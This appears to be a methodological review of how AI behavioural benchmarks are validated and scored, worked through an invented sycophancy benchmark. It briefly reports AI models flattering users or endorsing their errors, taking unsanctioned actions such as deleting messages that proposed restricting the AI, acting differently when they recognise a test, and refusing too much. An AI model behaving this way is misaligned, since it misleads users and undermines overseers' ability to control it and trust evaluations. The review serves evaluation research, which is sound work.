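# Reviewing AI behavioural benchmarks: validity, cross-cultural comparison and resistance to gaming

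## What behavioural benchmarks measure

A behavioural benchmark measures how an AI system tends to act, using a fixed set of test cases and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers build them to find out how often a language model flatters its users, refuses harmless requests, discriminates between groups of people or deceives. Other benchmarks measure ability, such as how many programming tasks a model can finish. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that interest in tendencies has grown and that the European Union's AI Code of Practice is among the sources that recommend considering them.

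A behavioural score is the share of cases in a particular test set in which a model did a certain thing. People who quote it are usually making a broader claim, such as that one model is more honest than another, and an independent reviewer has to decide whether the evidence supports that claim. Psychologists have worked on this problem, which they call validity, since the 1950s, and much of what a reviewer of AI benchmarks needs comes from their work.

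### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and the claim its makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer.

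Psychology has its own words for the parts of a test. The *construct* is the abstract property the test is meant to measure, such as honesty or sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). An *item* is one test case. The *scoring rule* turns each response into a number, and the *claim* is the published statement about the construct. For behaviour, the scoring rule often relies on a second language model with written instructions, known as an *LLM judge*. *The case for evaluating model behaviors*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the usual method as defining a judge, choosing a range of situations for the model, and averaging the judge's verdicts. One of the essay's sample questions is how often a model agrees with a user who is factually wrong.

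A hypothetical benchmark meant to measure sycophancy has 400 short conversations in English. In each one, a user states a mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, and the model replies. A judge marks whether the reply endorses the belief. The score is the percentage of replies that do, so lower is better. Model A endorses the belief in 48 replies (12%) and model B in 64 (16%). Model A's developer then announces that "A is less sycophantic".

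The arithmetic is right, but the items cover only one form of sycophancy, agreement with a factual error, and the developer's sentence leaves out the 400 conversations.

### Tendency and ability

Evaluators distinguish a system's *capabilities*, or what it can do, from its *propensities*, or what it tends to do. Scale AI's *PropensityBench*, which gives models a choice between safe and harmful actions in simulated high-stakes settings, describes this as the difference between "can-do" and "would-do" assessments.

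A model that solves 90% of a set of hard programming problems can solve such problems, provided it had not seen the answers before. Anyone can inspect the successes, and later failures do not cancel them. A low rate of bad behaviour does not establish in the same way that a model behaves well, because it covers only the cases tested, and the people who rely on the model care about all the untested cases.

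Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. If a model endorses a dangerous belief about medicines once in every 10,000 conversations on the subject, a test with 400 such conversations would contain no case about 96% of the time (0.9999 to the power of 400), yet a million real conversations would contain about a hundred. Jones and colleagues narrow this gap by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour, and extrapolating from the highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same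 distribution, which the makers of a 400-item benchmark can seldom show.

Rates of behaviour also vary with the setting. For *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran more than 600,000 evaluations of 23 models in 11 simulated environments, switching 12 features of the situation on or off at random. They counted unsanctioned actions, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting the AI. Two features that bear on a model's incentives had especially large effects. An explicit goal in the instructions and a hint that the humans involved had different aims each shifted the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5. Plain instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of also had a considerable effect.

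A behavioural rate therefore depends on both the model and the situations in which it is tested. Suppose that model A endorses a user's mistaken belief in 4% of conversations where the user mentions it in passing and in 20% where the user insists on it, while model B endorses it in 16% of both. With 200 conversations of each sort, A scores 12% and B 16%. With 100 in passing and 300 insistent, both score 16%. If every user insists, A is the more sycophantic model. The results differ only because the mix of conversations changes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises single summary rates for this reason, and adds that they often mix up a tendency with an ability when the situations vary in difficulty.

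Their main proposal concerns a further difference, which is that more of a tendency is not always better or always worse. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an ability item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a tendency, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

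P = k · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, k is a scaling constant, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In one of their examples, the test-taker chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an over-cautious system that takes the first option and a reckless one that takes the third both choose badly. A model can likewise agree with users too much or too little. One that contradicted every user would score a perfect 0% on the invented sycophancy benchmark but would be of little use to users who were right.

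### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is when someone repeats the measurement. *Validity* is how well evidence supports what people take the score to mean. A test can be very reliable and still mislead. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports such a case with a questionnaire for language models.

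Contreras wrote 300 items about habits particular to AI models, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and put them to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times each. The analysis yielded five traits. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to items on one trait go together, with a maximum of 1. It was at least .930 for every trait, and scores from separate runs correlated at .965 or more. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended responses from the same models and had 151 people rate 300 of the responses on the same five traits. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour averaged .09.

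Noise in the human ratings does not explain such a low figure, since ratings of that quality still allowed for correlations of .55 to .78. People rated how guarded a model is more consistently than any other trait, yet its correlation with self-description was −.14. Wordiness was a partial exception at .40. With only 25 models, the margins for any single trait are wide, but the 95% interval for the average runs from −.07 to .18. Other questionnaires may do better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that one based on the theory of planned behaviour predicted what models did where a standard personality inventory failed. The theory explains actions by attitudes, social norms and a sense of control.

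Contreras's scores are still a consistent record of how models describe themselves, so researchers can use them to study self-description, but they fail as a measure of how models act. Since the same scores can support one interpretation and not another, validity belongs to the interpretation, not the test. A reviewer's statement that a benchmark "is valid" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which interpretation of the scores is valid.

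### Where the ideas come from

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the committee's chief innovation, construct validation. An employer who wants to predict output can compare test scores with output. There is no equally good measure of anxiety or hostility, so the tester has to argue from a pattern of results that the test measures the trait.

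"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or how much students care about academic success. It also correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The weak correlations are evidence against the idea that it measures academic ambition. Similarly, no single observation can establish how sycophantic a model is.

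Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and examine all the correlations together. They described reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Published tests often did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, the scores depended more on the method than on the trait: classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated at .74, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and a word-association test of courtesy correlated at .13.

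By then, testers could choose among several kinds of validity and treat one as a substitute for another. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 chapter that validity is a single concept and that every kind of evidence bears on what a score means. He restated the case in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) and named two threats to validity: a test can leave out important parts of the construct, and its scores can reflect things unrelated to it.

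The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, also moved towards treating validity as a single concept. NISS (2015), a presentation from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, dates this shift to the 1985 edition. The 1999 edition stressed that validity and reliability depend on how people interpret scores for an intended use. The current edition dates from 2014, and in June 2024 the associations named a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

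The older names are still used as labels for kinds of evidence. *Content validity* is how well the items cover the whole construct and nothing else. *Convergent validity* is how closely scores agree with other measures of the same construct. *Discriminant validity* requires that scores agree less with measures of different constructs, so a sycophancy score that only tracked politeness would lack it. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict behaviour outside the test, which for models A and B means their conversations with real users.

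### From the score to the claim

Some philosophers disagree with Messick and hold that validity is a property of the test itself, so a test is valid if the construct causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, regard the two views as compatible because the philosophers' view is about what validity is and Messick's is about how to establish it. Messick's view matters more to a reviewer in practice, because a reviewer works from scores and documents and cannot observe sycophancy directly.

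Freiesleben and Zezulka treat every claim drawn from a benchmark as an inference that depends on assumptions beyond the measurement itself. In their procedure, which they take from educational testing, the reviewer states the intended inference exactly, lists the conditions under which it would hold, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

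The inference about model A has several stages, and each needs its own evidence. The claim that A endorsed fewer mistaken beliefs than B in these 400 conversations requires only that the judge marked the replies correctly. The claim that A would do so in other conversations of the same kind also requires a fair and sufficiently large sample of items, and models that had not trained on them. To call A less sycophantic in general, the developer also needs items that represent the other forms of sycophancy. A customer who picks A for that reason is also assuming that behaviour on the test carries over to real use. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) follows the validity theorist Michael Kane in setting out a similar chain, from scoring through generalisation and extrapolation to a decision.

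Reviewers of AI research have begun to work from explicit questions of this kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they define the construct precisely, whether they separate it from its neighbours (strategic deception from sycophancy, for example), and whether they test duller explanations such as memorisation. For the claim that "A is less sycophantic", a reviewer should ask, in this order:

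1. What does the developer mean by sycophancy, and how much of it do 400 conversations about mistaken beliefs cover?
2. Is the gap between 12% and 16% larger than chance would produce?
3. Do other measures of sycophancy, and records of real use, put A and B in the same order?
4. If someone translates the conversations, does the score still measure the same thing in each language?
5. Who decides which beliefs are mistaken, and which replies are endorsement and not ordinary courtesy, where cultures differ?
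6. Could the developer have improved A's score without changing how A behaves, for instance by training on the items?
7. Can a reply get a good mark from the judge and still be sycophantic?
8. Does either model behave differently when it recognises a test?
9. Who carried out the review, who paid for it, which standards did they follow, and what did they disclose?

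## Defining the behaviour and choosing test items

The developer of model A announced that it is less sycophantic than model B. People use that word for several kinds of behaviour, so a reviewer first has to find out which one the developer means. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from five dictionaries, most of which describe flattering powerful people to gain an advantage. AI researchers, however, have mostly studied agreement with users at the expense of the truth. The 400 conversations in the invented benchmark test only for agreement with factual errors, which none of the five dictionaries mentions.

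### From a concept to a score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels, adapted from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is everything people understand by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition that specifies what an observer would look for. *Measurement instruments*, such as instructions to annotators and scoring rules, turn what the observer finds into numbers, which are the *measurements*.

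Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers would first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Defining demeaning text as text that offends people or threatens their dignity would still be too vague to apply, so they would search social psychology and sociolinguistics for recognisable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. A text's score would be the number of times these patterns occur in it. The researchers would wait until this point to decide who should count the patterns (linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and to write instructions with examples and counterexamples.

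Writing the definition down before building the instrument lets people without technical training criticise it. A disabled reader might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". A programming error that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument, not the definition, and it takes a programmer to find it. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, came with only general definitions, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

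The sycophancy benchmark could define a reply as sycophantic if it affirms a false statement because the user has expressed belief in it. The scoring rule also has to cover less clear cases. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks how many tablets to take, and the model gives a dose without comment. If the judge passed 16 such replies from A, and B gave none, counting them as endorsements would raise A's score from 48 to 64, the same as B's. A reviewer should therefore read the judge's written instructions alongside a few dozen of the replies.

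### What the 400 conversations leave out

Messick's two threats to validity are now usually called *construct underrepresentation* (leaving something out) and *construct-irrelevant variance* (measuring something extra). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from trials of people working with AI tools. A trial may measure only the part of the work that AI makes easier, or the AI may raise scores by making people's writing more fluent or longer.

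The invented benchmark omits at least two forms of sycophancy. A model may give a correct answer and then withdraw it when the user objects, which a test can detect only in a conversation of several turns. A model may also praise users more than their work deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, point out that a model can flatter users while disagreeing with them, or agree without praising them, so a test of agreement does not detect undue praise.

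Their own measure, SyPr, shows how a definition becomes a score. They define praise as excessive when it goes beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. Praising a child for adding 5 and 5 may be appropriate, while the same praise for a mathematics professor is flattery. Each contribution gets a quality V and each user an expected ability E, both between 0 and 1. Warranted praise is

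W = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory and the researchers fit α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements. Warranted praise rises as users exceed expectations, but never above α. A language model marks each sentence of a reply for praise and its strength, which add up to the observed praise P. The excess is P − W, or zero if that is negative. Take α = 1, β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 4 for illustration, and a correct answer (V = 1). For a child with E = 0.2, W is about 0.96, and for a professor with E = 1 it is 0.5. A reply with P = 0.9 is then acceptable for the child and 0.4 too much for the professor. The full measure does this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result, and adds the three with weights.

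By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised users unduly in 15.1% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive. SyPr had a 92% chance of ranking a randomly chosen excessive reply above a warranted one, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 as a judge. The comparison favours SyPr somewhat, because the researchers had fitted its constants to their own labels, although on different replies. Two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the guidelines agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.581, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less well with the researchers (0.454 on average). People evidently recognise undue praise but disagree about where it begins, and norms of praise also vary between cultures.

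A benchmark's makers can also ask the public which behaviours belong together. Rehani and colleagues drew on dictionaries and earlier research to write 30 statements about a chatbot. In three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbots on these statements. The researchers' analysis reduced the list to eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

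The choice of conversations affected what the researchers could find. In the first study the chatbots hardly ever disagreed with users, so the statements about disagreement were useless. The second study included chatbots that challenged the user, and "Disagreed with A's points", scored in reverse, became the strongest of the three statements about uncritical agreement. Removing statements for statistical reasons can also narrow what a scale measures. The researchers dropped all their statements about sincerity because these caused problems in the analysis, although two of the five dictionaries include insincerity in their definition.

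If a benchmark covers several forms of sycophancy, its makers must decide how to combine them. Wallach and colleagues treat this decision as a separate part of content validity. Suppose a second set of conversations tests whether models withdraw correct answers, and A does so in 30% of them and B in 18%. With equal weights, A scores 21% overall and B 17%. If agreement with errors counts for three-quarters of the total, both score 16.5%, and if it counts for more than that, A is the less sycophantic model overall. The word "sycophancy" doesn't determine which weights are right. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components of a phenomenon separately, which lets readers apply their own weights.

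### Errors that are not sycophancy

A model may endorse a falsehood because the user believes it, or because it would give the same wrong answer to anyone. Only the first fits the definition of sycophancy, but the benchmark counts both, so gaps in a model's knowledge raise its sycophancy score. Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark depends on knowledge it isn't meant to measure, its makers test that knowledge directly and adjust the scores.

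For the invented benchmark, a reviewer can put each of the 400 claims to each model as a neutral question, in a new conversation with no sign of what the user thinks. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it is best to ask several times. Suppose A gets 12 of the claims wrong and B gets 40 wrong, including the same 12. The reviewer sets aside all 40, so that both models face the same remaining items. If A had endorsed 12 of those 40 beliefs and B 36, the results are:

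| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 conversations | 48 (12%) | 64 (16%) |
| The 40 claims that one or both models get wrong | 12 | 36 |
| The 360 claims that both models know | 36 (10%) | 28 (8%) |

After the adjustment, B looks less sycophantic than A, but it still confirms users' mistakes more often because it more often fails to recognise them. The original figures are therefore useful to a customer who wants to know how often each model confirms a false belief, while the adjusted figures are the right ones for assessing the developer's claim about sycophancy. The benchmark's makers could avoid the adjustment by using only claims that every model can identify as false, but they would then omit the obscure subjects on which users most need correction.

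Requiring answers in a particular format can distort scores in a similar way. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured format such as JSON, which some models handle badly. They suggest testing formatting ability separately or allowing retries.

### Where the items come from

The items in a benchmark are a sample from all the conversations its makers might have included. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends expert review and an explicit map of the content. A map for sycophancy might cross four forms (agreeing with errors, withdrawing correct answers, giving undue praise and accepting a question's flawed assumption) with five subjects, such as medicine, law, science, moral questions and the user's own writing. If 400 conversations were spread evenly, each of the 20 cells would have 20. The invented benchmark covers at most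 five cells, all for the same form.

Results can vary greatly with subject matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues found undue praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry, so a test with only chemistry questions would have detected almost none.

The makers also have to choose items to fill the cells. They can draw items at random from a defined population, choose them to cover a plan, filter a larger collection by a rule, or take whatever is at hand, which is called *convenience sampling*. Bean and colleagues' example of convenience sampling is AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that suit hand arithmetic, so the results would not predict how models do with larger numbers. For the sycophancy benchmark, a list of popular myths from the web would be a convenience sample. Many websites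 debunk such myths, and models have probably learned the corrections, whereas real users also make mistakes that nobody has written about. A reviewer should ask where the 400 beliefs came from and whether the makers tried more than one wording of each, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

### How existing benchmarks compare

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest check of these practices. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not present a suitable new benchmark, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of these. In a trial on 50 papers, the screening wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

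One main reviewer coded each paper, and a second reviewer independently coded a random 46. Over 30 questions, the pairs gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. The researchers corrected this for chance with the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the observed agreement and k the number of possible answers. The average was 0.524, which they call moderate. Agreement was much lower on the questions behind the best-known results:

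| Question | Result | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78.2% do | 54% | 0.073 |
| Is the definition contested? | 47.8% of those definitions are | 49% | 0.317 |
| How did the makers sample the items? | 12.3% by convenience alone, another 27.0% partly so | 38% | 0.122 |
| Does the paper offer evidence of validity? | 53.4% do | 54% | 0.305 |

Two experts agreed on whether a paper contains a definition little more than half the time. If each had said yes to a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed on about 66%. The agreement rates are rough because they cover only 46 papers, but the 78.2% is best read as the share of papers in which one reader saw a definition. The low agreement may mean that the review's question was vague. It may equally mean that many papers do not state their definitions plainly, since experts should seldom disagree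 about an explicit one. The review's figures for convenience sampling are also inconsistent, as a later passage gives a total of 27.0% but the results section implies 39.3%.

The 53.4% figure for evidence of validity includes papers that offered only an argument that their tasks were realistic, so it does not mean that 53.4% of the benchmarks are valid. The results also do not transfer easily to behavioural benchmarks, because only 8.1% of the sample concerned alignment, the field that covers most tests of behaviour, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

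The review supports the conclusion that a reviewer has to check whether a published benchmark has a clear definition, a planned sample and evidence of validity, rather than assume that it does. Others have drawn stronger conclusions that the review does not support. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025), in its press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, wrote that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. This conflates contested definitions with missing ones, since a benchmark can define harmlessness exactly even if researchers disagree about what it is. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite the review to support their view that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

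### Whether a benchmark needs a theory

A definition and a well-chosen set of items may still not establish what a score means. To address this, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a *nomological network*, a stated theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that benchmarks of abstract abilities need one.

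Freiesleben reaches this view by comparing it with the alternatives. Messick's approach, which justifies each inference from a score, does little to help researchers work out what a construct such as reasoning is. The rival view is that the construct must cause the scores, but nobody has the evidence to show this for language models. Researchers have traced internal mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but not for reasoning as a whole. With a network, they don't need to establish whether the construct exists inside the model, because the construct gets its meaning from its relations to other things.

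In his procedure, researchers first write down the network, including the tasks that make up the construct and the neighbouring constructs. They then build a benchmark for each task, check whether the correlations between scores match the theory, and revise the benchmarks or the network if they do not. In his example, which uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

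A network for sycophancy might predict that models which endorse errors also tend to withdraw correct answers, that they endorse errors less often when the user expresses no opinion, and that endorsement does not depend on general knowledge. It would also need to specify how sycophancy relates to warmth. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. Either the scale partly measures warmth, or warmth is part of what people mean by sycophancy. Freiesleben concedes that there is no straightforward way to settle such conflicts, and would usually suspect the benchmark first. The ratings cannot settle this one because they compare conversations, not models.

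Salaudeen and colleagues agree that networks are vital for claims about constructs and note that AI research mostly lacks them. Unlike Freiesleben, they start with the claim, because many useful claims are not about constructs. A claim may be about a *criterion*, something directly measurable, such as accuracy on multiple-choice science questions. If the benchmark measures that criterion, the reviewer needs to check only that the items cover it and that the result holds in the settings where people will rely on it. If the claim is about a different criterion, such as accuracy on open-ended science questions, the developer should also show that the benchmark score predicts it. Only a claim about a construct, such as general reasoning, requires all the kinds of evidence, including a theory of how the construct relates to neighbouring ones.

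For most reviews this is the more practical approach. The developer of model A has no network and is unlikely to build one for a product announcement. It could instead claim that A endorses users' factual errors less often than B in short English conversations, which a reviewer can check without a theory of sycophancy. Freiesleben's argument becomes decisive if the developer insists on the word "sycophantic". Readers will then expect A to flatter less and to stand by its answers, and only a tested theory would justify that expectation.

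### Borrowing constructs from human psychology

Words such as sycophancy, honesty and personality come from descriptions of people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of the same traits in AI systems. They compare the practice to attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

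Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that does not include language models. The trait may not carry over to a model either, because theories of personality describe creatures with bodies and social lives. A model can also look typically human on a "Big Five" personality questionnaire by giving the same answer to every question. Some questions are worded in reverse, so the model's scores end up near the middle of the 1 to 5 scale, close to the human averages of about 2.9 to 3.7.

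Some researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether models' personality scores have convergent, discriminant and criterion validity, as psychologists do for people's scores. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that models lack personality, but argue that researchers can test whether a questionnaire works the same way for models as for people. They put the burden of proof on those who apply human traits to models, and would prefer new constructs based on how models actually differ.

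Freiesleben suggests starting with human theories, while accepting that a model's abilities may fit together differently, because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense even if the researchers mean something else. This is a good reason to know the human theory, but it does not show that the theory applies to models. New constructs also need evidence. Contreras's questionnaire used traits designed for language models, and the models' self-descriptions still did not match their behaviour.

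There are also few independent models on which to test any such theory. Freiesleben notes that researchers can easily give the same model many benchmarks, which is hard to do with human volunteers. But estimating correlations across models requires many different models, and Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals.

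Defining sycophancy by behaviour avoids part of the difficulty. Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters to gain something, but the invented benchmark records only whether a reply affirms a false belief. An observer can check this without attributing a motive to the model. If the developer then wrote that B "wants to be liked", the 64 endorsements would be no evidence for that claim.

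## Measuring the uncertainty in a score

Model A endorsed 48 of 400 mistaken beliefs (12%) and model B endorsed 64 (16%). Repeating the test with new conversations and another judge would change both numbers. A reviewer needs to know how much they would change before treating the 4-point gap as a difference between the models.

### Sources of variation

The benchmark's makers could have picked 400 other beliefs of the same kind. The models could have replied differently to the same conversations, because a language model draws each reply at random from a range of likely ones. The conversations or the judge's instructions could have been worded differently, and another judge could have marked the same replies differently.

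In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the first two sources across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, chance differences between replies usually mattered more than the choice of questions, so testers could gain a lot of precision by averaging several replies to each question.

Repeated runs also show whether a score comes from the same items each time. A model that scores 12% may endorse the same 48 beliefs every time, or it may endorse any of the 400 about one time in eight. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws this distinction for AI agents, based on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Developers can repair an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but it is harder to guard against failures that occur on different tasks in each run.

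Testers can make replies more uniform by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the replies are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. Lowering the temperature can also make the score less precise, since a model that gave a particular answer 60% of the time may now give it every time, which increases the differences between items.

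The evidence on wording is mixed. The Princeton researchers found that agents that coped well with technical faults could still fail when someone rephrased a request. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were too long and got cut off. Messing excluded this wording as a different task. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. How much wording matters therefore depends on which rewordings count as the same test, and a reviewer should ask to see the ones the makers rejected.

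The choice of judge can be the largest source of uncertainty in a score. Messing had three LLM judges mark 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several versions of the instructions. Differences between judges, including those specific to particular replies or instructions, accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 21%, and the wording of the instructions on its own for less than 0.5%. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.

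Most published error margins leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge, and adding items doesn't correct this. Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies, to calculate ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of these intervals contained the average over all the judges and wordings, because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion.

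### These items or all similar items

*NIST AI 800-3*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two quantities that a single score can estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls them *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of items, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all the items the makers might equally well have included. For model A, these are its endorsement rate in the 400 conversations and its endorsement rate in all conversations of that kind.

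Each needs its own confidence interval. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of endorsing each of 80 beliefs and never endorses the other 320, which gives an average of 12%. For the 400 conversations themselves, the only uncertainty comes from the random replies. For the wider population, the makers might also have drawn more or fewer of the beliefs that A tends to endorse. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

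| | These 400 conversations | All similar conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One reply to each | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Ten replies to each | 0.3 | 1.2 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. More replies can reduce the values in the first column almost to zero, but those in the second cannot fall below 1.2 without new conversations.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, explains that two models may differ significantly on the GPQA-Diamond questions themselves but not on the wider population of similar questions. The usual formula, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of items, gave valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the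 fixed set of benchmark questions.

Publishers sometimes make the opposite mistake. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals only on repeated runs of those tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, four have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

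An interval for the wider population also assumes that the items are a random sample from it. It does not account for the bias in a convenience sample, such as a list of popular myths from the web.

### Comparing two models on the same items

For a yes-or-no score with rate p over n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives a standard error of 1.6 points for A and 1.8 for B. If the two models had answered separate sets of conversations, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.6² + 1.8²), which is 2.45 points when calculated from the unrounded values. The 4-point gap is 1.6 standard errors (z = 1.6). By convention, a difference is significant if z is at least 1.96, because a gap that large would occur by chance only 5% of the time if the models were really alike.

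But A and B answered the same conversations, and some beliefs tempt both models. Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which removes this shared variation:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.74 points and z rises to 2.3. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points, compared with −0.8 to 8.8 without pairing. In this case both models endorse about 32 of the beliefs, A alone endorses 16 and B alone 32. The comparison depends on those last 48 conversations, because the models behaved alike in all the others.

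No one can calculate r from the two published percentages, so a reviewer should ask for item-by-item results. Pairing can greatly reduce the gap needed for significance when testers also average repeated replies. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points is enough.

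The same check applies to the 360 claims that both models could identify as false. A endorsed 36 of them and B endorsed 28. If they had 20 of these in common, A alone endorsed 16 and B alone endorsed 8. The paired z is then 1.6, so the data do not establish that A is more sycophantic than B.

### Related items and multiple comparisons

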